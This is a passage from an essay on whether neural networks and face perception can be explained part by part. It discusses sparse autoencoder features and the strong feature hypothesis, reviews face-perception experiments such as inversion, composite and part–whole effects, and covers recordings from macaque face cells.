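The number of contexts is a more pressing problem for neural networks. If a unit does one thing in computer code and another in poetry, two labels are enough to describe it. But if its response to a pair of eyes changes with every mouth, chin and hairline, the "context" is simply the remaining parts, and the list of labels becomes as long as the million-entry table of whole faces. Burnston recognises this problem and wants researchers to work out which changes of context alter a part's job and which don't. MT,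 for example, represents depth whether or not anything is moving. Evidence would favour contextualism about a network if it showed that a handful of contexts is enough to make a unit's effects predictable, and that someone can tell beforehand which context applies.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A label on a sparse autoencoder's atom is usually atomist in Burnston's sense, since it is supposed to hold for every input. Lewis Smith, who works on such autoencoders at Google DeepMind, questions this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, but that the strong version, on which all or nearly all of a network's features are directions, is much more speculative. People often also assume, without noticing, that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.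 Together, the strong version and this assumption imply that a long enough list of labelled atoms would describe everything a model computes. Some researchers have hoped to make AI safe by checking every feature on such a list.

Smith objects to the assumption about single meanings with the example of a computer program that uses a counter to repeat a step ten times. If a network had something similar, the inputs that activated the counter might have nothing describable in common, because the counter makes sense only as part of the procedure. Smith also found a milder case while studying how small language models handle grammar. Some atoms seemed to signal whether a noun was singular or plural, but the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, so the right label depends on which circuit you are trying to explain.

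Adding more atoms might make the decomposition worse. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, so that six atoms would describe its code. An autoencoder with more atoms than it needs could instead learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Each of the nine would be easy to label, but the list would hide how the model combines colours with shapes.

Smith argues against the strong hypothesis itself using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can know something tacitly, without any component that represents it. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A. Some variable has to register the choice, but the program may contain nothing that represents the reasons for it. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal search like this in a language model, but uses the example to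 show that a computation can involve this kind of tacit knowledge.

A list of active labels would miss tree search, but tree search is a poor example of something that resists decomposition. Programmers routinely explain it part by part, with one component that proposes moves, another that scores positions, and a rule that combines the scores. They are describing a procedure, and the reason for choosing A lies in how that procedure ran.

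This argument rests on the empirical premise that networks use some features that no direction represents. The premise is hard to test, because a researcher who fails to find a direction may have searched badly. In the discussion below the essay, Smith suggests that the strong hypothesis does seem to predict that there is a true set of features and that wide enough, well-tuned autoencoders should converge on it. If atoms kept splitting and regrouping however researchers trained the autoencoders, that would be evidence against the strong hypothesis. A commenter adds that researchers can't use current techniques to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true with features people can't understand.

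How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. Catching a model doing something worrying requires only that some of the relevant features be directions, which the weak hypothesis allows. To guarantee that the model contains nothing worrying, a researcher also needs the strong hypothesis to hold and each direction to have a single meaning.

### Neurons or state spaces

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about what an explanation should describe. On the Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, it should describe particular neurons and the connections between them. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the network theorist John Hopfield, it should describe the state space of a population, which is the same kind of space as a layer's activation space, and the path that the population's activity takes through it. In the moving-dots task, a Sherringtonian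 would trace which cells detect motion, which cells they feed, and how those cells add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian would treat the firing of the whole population as one point drifting towards one of two regions that correspond to the two answers, and would treat the question of which cells fire as secondary.

Speakers at the 2023 CCN workshop *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* included David Barack and John Krakauer, who are closely associated with this contrast. The organisers thought it unclear whether the two views could merge, the Hopfieldian one should absorb the Sherringtonian one, or both should remain as complementary perspectives. They wrote that the activity of single cells had failed to explain many cognitive phenomena, but that the Hopfieldians had yet to account for the different types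 of cell or for the circuits that give rise to the state spaces.

He and colleagues treat circuits and representations as belonging to different levels of description. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which they illustrate with a cash register. The levels are what the register computes (the sum of the prices), the procedure it uses (such as adding digits and carrying), and the hardware that carries out the procedure. Accounts of different levels don't compete, though they have to be consistent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and deny that a network has one true decomposition. A component at one level can have a mechanism of its own at the level below, and neither level is more real. They therefore think interpretability researchers can dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism.

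In an artificial network, the weights and the input together fix every activation (leaving aside any deliberate randomness), so the two views can differ over which description predicts more, but not over what happens. If networks with quite different weights followed the same paths through their state spaces, one Hopfieldian description would apply to all of them, while each would need its own wiring diagram. But if small changes to the wiring altered behaviour in ways that couldn't be predicted from the paths, researchers would need the wiring.

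Neither result would show that the network is holistic. If each axis of a state space means the same thing everywhere in the space, then reading a point's coordinates is unit-by-unit decomposition, with directions as the units. The Hopfieldian view conflicts with unit-by-unit decomposition only if the meaning of a step along one axis depends on the position along the others.

### Explaining a network as a whole

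In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) want "holistic" explanations, which cover how the whole system is organised, and they expect to get them by taking networks apart. They contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which divides up the work of explaining rather than the network. Researchers using that strategy build different tools for different situations, such as a tool that might highlight the part of a picture that mattered most to one classification.

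Their example of what this misses is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show which part of the image caused the error, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to understand and similar ones easy to predict.

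Kästner and Crook's most detailed example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classification network. Chris Olah and colleagues grouped the neurons in its early layers by what they respond to, then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. They found that simple edge filters feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. To test this account, they built replacement curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, and these responded much like the originals.

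This partly answers the argument about terabytes and paragraphs, because a few sentences described the algorithm in a circuit of more than 50,000 parameters. It also bears on holism, because the rebuilt circuit should have behaved differently if the description had left out interactions that strongly affected the circuit's behaviour. But the description included how the detectors connect, and nobody could have rebuilt the circuit from the label "curve detector" alone. Curves are also a favourable case, since they are made of short pieces of line in a regular arrangement. And there can still be exceptions when the overall match is close, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases still applies.

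Kästner and Crook reply to the objection that neural networks defy decomposition by arguing that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only a serious attempt will show how far a given network can be taken apart. Rebuilding could measure that degree by replacing a component with something that does only what its description says and testing how much of the network's behaviour remains, especially on unusual combinations of parts.

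## Experiments on how people perceive faces as wholes

Olah and colleagues could test their account of a curve detector by rebuilding the detector. Psychologists can't rebuild a person's visual system, so they test for holistic processing with behavioral experiments. They keep part of a face the same, change what surrounds it or turn the whole picture upside down, and see whether people respond to the part differently. Most of the evidence that people see faces as wholes comes from four such experiments.

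### Upside-down faces

In *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, Yin (1969) showed people pictures of faces and then tested their memory for them. The pictures were upright both times, upside down both times, or upright one time and upside down the other. Anything might be hard to recognise upside down, so Yin also used pictures of other things that people normally see one way up. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, list these as houses, aeroplanes, bridges, stick figures in motion, and costumes from the 17th and 18th centuries. All of them tended to be harder to remember upside down, but the effect was disproportionately large for faces. Yin concluded that one factor affects anything with a usual way up and another is specific to faces.

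Carey and Diamond (1994) reported that inversion typically reduces accuracy by 20–30% for faces and 0–10% for other classes of object. In *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026) showed 202 young adults a face from the front for 0.4 seconds, then asked which of three faces turned partly to one side was the same person. People chose correctly 78.6% of the time with upright faces and 53.6% with inverted ones, where guessing would give 33%. The effect was very large, with a Cohen's d (here, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) of 2.10.

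Faces are harder to recognise upside down, even though the eyes, nose and mouth and the distances between them are unchanged. Many psychologists infer that inversion interferes with the use of the parts' arrangement, but it might just make each part harder to recognise. The evidence on single parts is mixed. *Facial inversion effects* reports that people also do worse with an isolated forehead, nose or chin when it is upside down, while Leong and colleagues cite several studies in which inverting a single part made no difference. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "Holistic," "Configural," and "Relational"*, count the inversion effect as only an indirect measure of holistic processing because other objects show some inversion effect too. A larger effect for faces could come from more of the same kind of processing that people use for other objects.

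### The Thatcher illusion

Peter Thompson made his illusion from a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. You cut out the eyes and the mouth, turn each one upside down, and paste them back where they were. The upright face now looks grotesque. Turn the whole picture over, though, and it is remarkably hard to see that anything is wrong. (The eyes and mouth are then the right way up on the page, and the rest of the face isn't.)

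*Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces* reports a test of whether turning a face upside down hides every kind of defect. Participants rated faces from 1 (normal) to 7 (bizarre) at angles from upright to fully inverted. Some faces had inverted or displaced eyes and mouths. Others had whitened eyes and blackened teeth, which look odd but don't change the arrangement of features. Ratings of normal faces and faces with recoloured eyes and teeth rose steadily with the angle. Ratings of the rearranged faces broke from this pattern somewhere between 90° and 120°. So rotation has a particular effect on how people see the arrangement of features.

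It is less clear that this is special to faces. *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing* (Richler, Palmeri and Gauthier, 2012) cites a comparison of faces with many categories of object, in which the illusion for faces was not exceptionally large.

### The composite face effect

Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. The two halves seemed to fuse into a stranger's face, and people had trouble identifying the person in either half. *The Composite Face Illusion*, a review by Murphy, Gray and Cook (2017), describes the control, in which one half is shifted sideways. Both halves are still visible but no longer form a face, and the top becomes easier to name. The interference also disappeared when Young and colleagues turned the composites upside down. Quinn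 and colleagues (2025), in *A Composite Face Effect for Vertically Divided Faces*, found a similar effect with left and right halves.

For unfamiliar faces, researchers use a matching task instead. In Leong and colleagues' version, two composites appear one after the other for 0.2 seconds each, with a half-second gap between them. The bottom halves always differ, and the participant has to ignore them and say whether the top halves are the same. The effect is measured on trials with identical tops, where people answered correctly 81.0% of the time when the halves were misaligned and 74.2% when they were aligned (d = 0.58).

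Researchers have argued for years about whether this standard design is good enough. If alignment made people readier to answer "different", accuracy on "same" trials would fall even though people could tell the tops apart as well as before. Richler and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading participants about how often the answer would be "same" changed the measured effect, which shouldn't happen if the effect reflects perception alone. They prefer the complete design, where the bottom halves can match as well. On congruent trials both halves are the same or both are different, and on incongruent trials only one half is the same. Researchers then calculate d′, which measures how well people tell "same" from "different" regardless of any bias towards one answer, and check whether congruency matters more when the halves are aligned.

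Jin, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitation and Interference Are Asymmetric in Holistic Face Processing*, cite a meta-analysis that put the average composite effect at a partial eta squared of 0.32, which means the effect accounts for about a third of the variation left after setting aside the experiment's other effects. Piepers and Robbins, who defend the standard design, object that by the complete measure people apparently process even misaligned novel objects holistically, and they call such results "bizarre".

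### The part–whole effect

Tanaka and Farah had people study faces and then tested their memory for single features. On some trials people chose between two noses, one of which came from a face they had studied. On others they chose between two whole faces that were identical except for the nose. People did better with the whole faces, even though the shared features gave no clue to the right answer. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) report 65% correct for parts alone and 77% for parts in a whole face. For houses, the figures were 81% and 79%. People also did no better with the whole when faces were scrambled or inverted.

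The comparison with houses tests for an interaction like the one with the four faces. Adding the whole raises accuracy by 12 points for faces and lowers it by 2 for houses, so the effect of context differs by 14 points between the two kinds of object. Leong and colleagues found a similar gain for faces, from 67.6% to 77.7% (d = 1.22), when they showed each face for one second and tested it half a second later.

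People may recognise parts better in a whole face partly because the test then resembles what they studied. In an experiment that Leong and colleagues cite, participants who learned isolated parts instead of whole faces then recognised those parts less well inside a whole face, which is evidence against the idea that a face always helps. But the similarity between study and test can't be the entire explanation, because Tanaka and Farah's participants also studied whole houses and gained nothing from seeing them again.

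### Three meanings of "holistic"

At least a dozen tasks claim to measure holistic processing of faces. Richler and colleagues sort most of them by what "holistic" would have to mean for the task to measure it:

- Failure of selective attention: people can't ignore the rest of the face when told to. The composite task measures this.
- Sensitivity to configuration: the arrangement of the parts matters. The inversion effect and the Thatcher illusion belong here, and the composite task partly does, because it involves moving the halves apart.
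- A whole greater than the sum of its parts: people do better with the whole face than their performance with the parts would predict. The part–whole task is meant to show this.

Processing that is "holistic" in one sense need not be holistic in another. For example, someone might use the whole face whenever it helps and ignore it whenever the experimenter asks, and so show a part–whole effect but no composite effect. Richler and colleagues also object to using "holistic" for both a result and its explanation, because people then treat the result as proof of the explanation.

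Sensitivity to configuration is the weakest evidence that parts interact. Piepers and Robbins distinguish the basic layout that all faces share, with eyes above nose above mouth, from second-order relations, which are the spacings that vary from face to face. A list of parts can include one of these spacings, such as the distance between the eyes. The visual system has to use the positions of both eyes to compute that distance, so the parts may well interact at that stage. Once computed, though, the distance could add to the evidence about who someone is, just as eye colour does.

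### How well the measures agree

If a single process produced all these effects, people with a large composite effect should also tend to have a large part–whole effect. *What Can Individual Differences Reveal about Face Processing?* (Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine, 2014) describes two tests of this. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03). DeGutis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 when they scored each effect by subtraction (whole minus part, for instance) and 0.44 when they scored the same data by regression. For the part–whole effect, regression uses everyone's results to predict each person's whole-face score from their score on isolated parts, then measures how far their actual score is above or below that prediction. Even with a correlation of 0.44, the two measures share only about a fifth of their variance.

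Leong and colleagues also scored by regression, but used the standard composite task, whereas DeGutis and colleagues had used the complete one. They added the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn six faces and then have to pick them out from new angles and in noisy pictures. The correlations were:

| | Part–whole | Composite | Face memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
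| Part–whole | | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| Composite | | | 0.08 |

Noise weakens the correlation between two measures, and both of these measures are noisy. The composite score had a reliability of 0.44 among the British participants and 0.66 among the Malaysian ones, and the part–whole score had reliabilities of 0.42 and 0.68. If the two effects were the same, the highest correlation to expect would be the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.43 for the British group and 0.67 for the Malaysian group. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain a correlation of −0.12.

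The links with face memory matter because people often assume that holistic processing makes us good at recognising faces. People with larger inversion and part–whole effects remembered faces better, even after Leong and colleagues adjusted for memory for cars. The size of the composite effect didn't predict face memory. A factor analysis, which looks for common sources of variation behind several scores, put face memory, inversion and part–whole on one component and the composite effect almost alone on another. Earlier results conflict on whether the composite effect is linked to face recognition. Yovel and colleagues describe three studies that found a link and one that didn't.

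Leong and colleagues suggest that task format could account for much of their pattern. In the face memory, inversion and part–whole tasks, the right answer is always on the screen, but in the composite task, half the trials have no matching top. Spotting a match and ruling one out may be different skills, in which case the two components reflect this difference between the tasks. Together, the components also explained only 35% of the variation.

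The measures can also give different results for the same face. In *A Featural Account for Own-Face Processing?*, Lee, Janssen and Estudillo (2022) asked 50 people to identify their own face, a friend's and a stranger's. Turning the faces upside down made all three harder to identify. Aligning the top half of a face with the bottom half of a stranger's affected identification of only the friend's and the stranger's faces. People see their own face mostly in a mirror, often while attending to some detail of it, and this may teach them to treat its parts separately.

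Jin and colleagues offer a reason why the composite and part–whole effects disagree. The rest of a face can help someone judge a part (facilitation) or get in the way (interference). The standard composite task measures only interference, and they think the part–whole task mostly measures facilitation. To test whether the two go together, they measured both in the complete composite task, asking people to judge sometimes the top half of a face and sometimes the bottom. In their first experiment, they found facilitation for both halves but interference only when people judged the top. In a second experiment, they varied how often people had to judge each half. The less often people judged a half, the more the other half sped up their judgments of it, while interference stayed about the same. Facilitation therefore seems to depend partly on strategy, and interference less so. Jin and colleagues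 haven't yet tested whether this distinction explains results in the part–whole task.

### Adding up the parts of a face

Gold, Mundy and Tjan (2012), in *The Perception of a Face Is No More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, defined "more than the sum of its parts" precisely. They took photographs of six faces and covered all but four small, soft-edged windows, one each for the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. On each trial, a person saw one of these features, or all four together, for half a second and then picked the matching image out of six. A computer adjusted the contrast to find the person's contrast threshold, the lowest contrast at which they chose correctly half the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Sensitivity, S, is 1 divided by this threshold, so someone who needs half the contrast has twice the sensitivity.

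The integration index compares sensitivity to the whole with sensitivity to the parts:

Φ = S²(all four) / [S²(left eye) + S²(right eye) + S²(nose) + S²(mouth)]

An index of 1 means that people do as well with the whole face as they would by combining the separate features in the best possible way. If the evidence from each feature carries its own independent noise, the best way is a weighted sum, and the predicted squared sensitivity to the whole is the sum of the squared sensitivities to the features. Suppose a face has three features, and someone's sensitivities to them are 2, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the predicted sensitivity to the whole is √6, or about 2.45. If the person's actual sensitivity to the whole is 3, the index is 9/6 = 1.5, which means they do better with the whole face than the best combination of its features predicts. If they used only the best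 feature, the index would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

Richler and colleagues' summary of the index omits the squares. Without them, the predicted sensitivity in this example would be 4, and a person who combined the parts perfectly would seem to perform badly.

The average index for five people was 0.82, which was not reliably different from 1. Gold and colleagues wondered whether showing four features on their own had discouraged people from seeing a face, so they put the features into an average face and tested five more people. The index was 0.84. With inverted features, it fell to 0.51 without the background face and 0.61 with it, yet inversion had no overall effect on sensitivity to single features. This suggests a different reading of the inversion effect, in which people get no holistic bonus from upright features but combine them about as well as adding up the evidence from each would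 allow, and combine inverted features less well.

With groups of only five and an index that varied considerably from person to person, a modest bonus could have gone undetected. But the result has held up under similar conditions. *Integration of Facial Information is Sub-Optimal* (Gold, Tjan and Shotts, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which people fell short of the prediction. Gold, Barker and colleagues (2014) then tested whether familiarity makes the difference, using two groups of seven close friends who had known each other for about four or six years. Each person identified features from friends' faces and from faces in the other group. No average index was above 1 for either kind of face. If anything, practice during the experiment lowered the index, because people got better at recognising eyes alone but did not carry all of this improvement over to the whole face.

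Shen and Palmeri (2014), in *The Perception of a Face Can Be Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, noticed that Gold and colleagues' six faces all had essentially the same configuration. If the distance between the eyes is the same in every face, it can't help anyone tell the faces apart. They repeated the procedure and again found an index near 1 for faces like these. When they let the configuration vary as much as it does in real faces, the index rose significantly above 1.

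So people can do better with a whole face than the sum of its parts predicts, provided that the relations between the parts carry information, but that doesn't yet show that the code is holistic. Gold, Barker and colleagues point out that an index above 1 is possible only if people fail to use some of the available information when they see a part alone. Spacing is a likely example, since the distance from nose to mouth is much harder to judge with only one of them in view. A visual system that kept a separate entry for each distance and added it to the others would also exceed the prediction. Ölander, Muukkonen and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Facial Features under Memory Load*, note that integration can also exceed the optimum when people are uncertain where the features will appear, since a whole face would show them where to look.

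Richler and colleagues accept the index as a precise measure of one meaning of "holistic", but deny that it can show whether people process faces holistically in other senses of the word. They also point out that Gold and colleagues didn't test other objects. If the index for cars were 0.4, the 0.82 for faces would be evidence that faces are special after all.

In Ölander and colleagues' own experiment, eight people adjusted a face until its identity matched a target's, either with the target beside it or from memory a second and a half later. They did the same with only the upper or lower part of the face. People were more precise with whole faces, but only by about as much as a model that combined two separate features would predict. The researchers also used the memory task to test whether memory adds noise to a single representation of the whole face or to each feature before the features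 are combined. For six of the eight people, models that added noise to each feature separately fitted better. Because each "feature" was half a face, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people join the eyes and eyebrows into one feature.

### A composite effect from separate parts

The composite effect looks like the best evidence that the parts of a face fuse, but a very simple model with separate codes for the two halves can produce it. Here is a toy version, with invented numbers. Let T be the difference between the two top halves and B the difference between the two bottom halves, each running from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The person is trying to judge T, but some of B gets in:

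judged difference = T + w × B

The weight w is 0.4 when the halves are aligned and 0.1 when they are misaligned. The person answers "different" if the judged difference is above 0.3.

| Top halves | Bottom halves | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (T = 0) | Completely different (B = 1) | 0.40: "different", wrong | 0.10: "same", right |
| Slightly different (T = 0.15) | Completely different (B = 1) | 0.55: "different", right | 0.25: "same", wrong |

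The first row shows the composite effect. The second shows facilitation, because the bottom half helps the person notice a small but real difference at the top. The model has one number for the tops and one for the bottoms, each with a good label, and nothing in it represents a whole face. For aligned faces, the judged difference is a plain sum in which γ is zero. Alignment changes only how much the bottom half affects the decision.

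Richler and colleagues note that models with template-like representations of faces and models with independent dimensions for separate parts can both reproduce people's behavior in the composite task. A composite effect in a neural network therefore would not show which kind of representation the network uses.

Richler and colleagues favour an explanation much like the toy model. They propose that people get so much practice attending to all the parts of a face together that they can't easily stop when an experimenter asks them to. One of their experiments mixed faces with unfamiliar, made-up objects. People found it harder to ignore the irrelevant half of an object just after seeing an aligned face than just after seeing a misaligned one. A habit of attention might carry over from one trial to the next, but it is hard to see how a stored pattern of a face could affect how people see an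 object with different parts in different places. Failures of selective attention also increase as people gain expertise with objects other than faces.

If the judgments include some random noise, the toy model predicts that moving w from 0.1 to 0.4 will raise d′ on congruent trials by exactly as much as it lowers d′ on incongruent ones, because the same leak that helps in one case hurts in the other. In Jin and colleagues' first experiment, when people judged the top half, aligning the halves raised d′ by 0.44 on congruent trials and lowered it by 0.56 on incongruent ones, which is reasonably close. When they judged the bottom half, aligning the halves raised d′ by 0.30 on congruent trials but didn't lower it on incongruent ones. A single fixed leak can't produce that. A part-based account needs something more, such as weights that change with what the other half shows, which would be an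 interaction between the halves.

Response times can also be used to test whether people process facial features separately. In *Second-Order Facial Features Are Processed Analytically in Composite Faces*, Cheng and Little (2025) used drawn faces that differed in the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. People had to check both features to decide whether a face belonged to a target category. Each feature could be easy to judge (far from the category's boundary) or hard (close to it). People might check the features one after the other (serially), check both at once (in parallel), or pool the evidence from both into one running total. Researchers call this last strategy coactive processing and regard it as the strongest form of holism.

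These possibilities predict different patterns of response times. Suppose that an easy feature takes 300 milliseconds to check and a hard one 400. For the coactive case, suppose that the total has to reach 1,200 units, and that a hard feature supplies 1 unit per millisecond and an easy one 2. The average times would be:

| | Both hard | One hard, one easy | Both easy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
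| Serial | 800 | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| Parallel | 400 | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Coactive | 600 | 400 | 300 | +100 |

The contrast is the time saved by making one feature easy when the other is hard, minus the time saved when the other is easy. It is zero in the serial case, negative in the parallel case, and positive in the coactive case.

The drawn faces produced a composite effect in the usual task, but Cheng and Little found no strong evidence of coactive processing. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people checked the features serially on some trials and in parallel on others. Splitting the faces made serial checking more common. They had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier study with blended photographs. However, Fifić and Townsend had found some signs of coactive processing for the same two spacings in a similar task, so the question remains open. Sorting drawings into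 learned categories also differs considerably from recognising a friend. Even coactive processing would not have shown an interaction in the sense of γ, because it adds up the evidence from eyes and lips.

### The case for face templates

The alternative to separate part codes is a template, a single stored pattern that the visual system compares with the whole face at once. Tanaka and Farah held that the representation people use to recognise a face "is not composed of the faces' parts". On this view, people can't ignore the bottom half of a face because they have no separate code for the top half.

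Young and colleagues found that the halves of an upside-down composite didn't interfere with each other, even though they were aligned as well as those of an upright one. The template account explains this naturally, because a template for upright faces wouldn't match an upside-down one. An attention account has to add that the habit applies only, or more strongly, to upright faces. Richler and colleagues reply that the complete composite task does show holistic processing of inverted faces, and that the difference from upright faces is one of degree.

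Piepers and Robbins cite experiments in which holistic effects grew when researchers blurred the faces or showed them away from the centre of vision. Blur removes the fine detail of the parts, so people seem to have coarse information about the whole that doesn't depend on that detail. *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit* also supports this, since a coarse pattern could remain intact when the two halves have different skin tones and outlines that don't quite meet.

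There is also evidence that people process the shapes of facial features and the distances between them together. Yovel and colleagues describe a study in which people who were good at noticing changes in the shape of features in upright faces were also good at noticing changes in their spacing. There was almost no such correlation for inverted faces or houses. If the visual system represented shape and spacing separately, it would be odd for the two skills to correlate only for upright faces. Leong and colleagues gave participants a task with large letters made up of small ones, in which some people are quicker to see the large letter. How strongly participants favoured the large letter was unrelated to the size of their composite effect, so a general tendency to attend to the whole can't explain that effect, though a habit specific to faces still could.

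A pure template model needs too many templates, as with the million faces that differ in 20 features. A face changes with viewpoint, expression and hairstyle, and if a template can't be broken into parts, each variation needs a new one. Piepers and Robbins reject the pure version for this reason and because of evidence that information about parts contributes separately to recognition. They prefer a model in which the visual system processes the parts and the whole in parallel. Behrmann and colleagues also argue against a single unified template.

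Even a template might be a sum of parts. Gold, Barker and colleagues describe the simplest kind, a linear template, which compares a picture with the stored pattern point by point and adds up the matches. The eyes' contribution to that total doesn't depend on the mouth. A cell that worked this way could be correctly labeled "Anna's face" and still have a γ of zero. It would be holistic in the stronger sense if it also responded to how features vary together. These tasks measure only people's final decisions, after any weighting and any threshold, and a threshold can make a plain sum look like an interaction.

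## Recordings and models of face-selective neurons

Recording from neurons, usually in macaque monkeys, is a more direct way to study how a brain represents faces. A macaque's temporal lobe contains several small regions, known as face patches, where many cells fire more for faces than for other objects. Researchers find the patches with a brain scanner and then lower electrodes into them. Most of the recordings below come from a middle patch (ML) and two patches further forward (AM and AF). AM seems to be the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain, so it is a natural place to look for single cells that respond to whole faces.

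### One axis across the whole face

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs of faces and used the landmarks' positions to describe each face's shape. They then warped every photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, which left only the face's appearance, such as its texture. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most, to summarise each face with 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance.

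They showed two monkeys 2,000 faces generated from such numbers and recorded from 205 cells. Each cell's response was close to a weighted sum. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write it as

r = c·f + c₀

Here f lists the face's feature values, c lists the cell's weights for them, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis. Suppose a cell has weights of 3, 1 and 0 for three features, and a constant of 10. A face with the values 2, −1 and 3 gives 6 − 1 + 0 + 10 = 15. A face with the values 1, 2 and −3 gives 3 + 2 + 0 + 10, which is also 15, although the two faces differ in every feature.

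Chang and Tsao worked out a real cell's axis during the recording, generated faces that differed only in directions at right angles to it, and found that the cell responded almost identically to all of them. This explains an old puzzle about AM, where some cells respond to just a few faces that look nothing like one another. The axis model explained 57% of the variance in responses to new faces, out of the roughly 71% that any model could explain given the noise in the cells. A rival model, in which each cell responds most to one particular face and less to faces further from it, explained 42%. From the activity of all 205 cells, Chang and Tsao could also identify, about 75% of the time, which of 40 faces a monkey had seen.

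They describe most of their 50 dimensions as "holistic" because each involves several parts of the face. For example, the first shape dimension changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. The average cell was tuned to about six dimensions, so its label would have to list six such mixtures and their proportions. There is no word for what the cell responds to, although 50 weights describe it well.

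This isn't holism in the sense of γ, however. The shape dimensions are weighted sums of landmark positions, so raising the eyes changes the total by the same amount wherever the mouth is. Chang and Tsao's fitted model also applies a nonlinear function to the total before predicting the firing rate, which can make a plain sum look like an interaction. A weighted sum predicts firing well only in the right coordinates. When Chang and Tsao used features derived from pixel brightness instead, the explained variance fell to about 30%. Earlier stages of the visual system must therefore do much nonlinear processing before a weighted sum is enough, and the axis doesn't describe that processing.

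### Is the axis code a code for identity?

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, deny that Chang and Tsao cracked the code for recognising individuals. They call the idea of one cell per face a straw man, since researchers had proposed population codes for faces decades earlier. They also object that the study never establishes what result would have counted as failure, since with 50 dimensions, a space built from pictures of round fruit might have fitted the cells too. This is partly unfair, because the favourite-face and pixel models could have fitted the cells better and didn't, but neither comparison tests whether a space built from fruit would fit.

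Rossion and Taubert's more serious objection is that decoding information from neural activity doesn't show that the brain uses it. Different spoken words would probably produce different patterns in a monkey's auditory cortex, and a researcher might reconstruct the words from them, but this would teach us little about how people understand language. They point out that monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell individual monkeys' faces apart, and that in several studies they did no worse when the faces were upside down. Destroying the region that contains most of the face patches only slightly affects how well monkeys recognize individuals, but it severely impairs their ability to judge where another animal is looking.

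Electrical stimulation of face patches distorts how faces look but not how other objects look, so the patches affect perception. The brain may still recognise individuals by some other means.

### Swapping eyes, mouths and heads

An axis could cover the whole face or only the eyes. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, tested this with a larger version of the four-faces example. They cut up photographs of ten monkeys and recombined the pieces into realistic new pictures. They paired every monkey's eyes with every monkey's mouth, which made 100 faces, and did the same for inner and outer faces, heads and bodies, and monkeys and backgrounds. The full set had 1,350 images, including the separate parts, with everything shown at three sizes. They needed to record each cell's response to every image at least ten times,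 so they used electrodes that could follow the same cell for one to two weeks. They recorded from 208 face-selective cells, 80 in AM and 128 in AF.

For each cell, they calculated how much of the variation in its response came from the eyes, the mouth, and the interaction between them (γ in the earlier example). In one AF cell, the mouth accounted for 47% of the variation, and the eyes and the interaction for 1% each. This cell fired for one monkey's mouth, whatever face the mouth was in. Most cells likewise responded to a single part, and interactions explained very little in any patch or any type of swap. When the researchers pasted a pair of eyes onto a different monkey in a different scene, the cells that preferred those eyes still responded, even when the eyes took up only 0.3% of the picture.

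These cells look much easier to label than Chang and Tsao's, but the two results are compatible. Suppose one dimension raises the eyes and the hairline together, and another raises the eyes while lowering the hairline. If a cell gives both dimensions the same weight, the hairline cancels out and the cell responds only to the height of the eyes. A researcher who looks only at the weights may therefore think a cell responds to a mixture of whole-face dimensions when it responds to one part.

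The labels are still rough. Waidmann and colleagues include the eyebrows and forehead in "eyes", and they accept that a cell might respond to a combination of features within that region. Their results also don't rule out single cells that combine other kinds of parts. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* reports that neurons combine the directions a monkey's head and body are facing, and do so more strongly when the body is upright.

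### Faces in everyday objects

People often see faces in objects, such as a frying pan with two eggs in it. The eggs look like eyes only because of where they are, so these pictures separate the arrangement of a face from its parts. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight macaques 100 such pictures and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without an illusory face. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, which contains the face patches, at 208 sites in its central part and 163 in its anterior part. The recording at each site combines the activity of several neighbouring cells.

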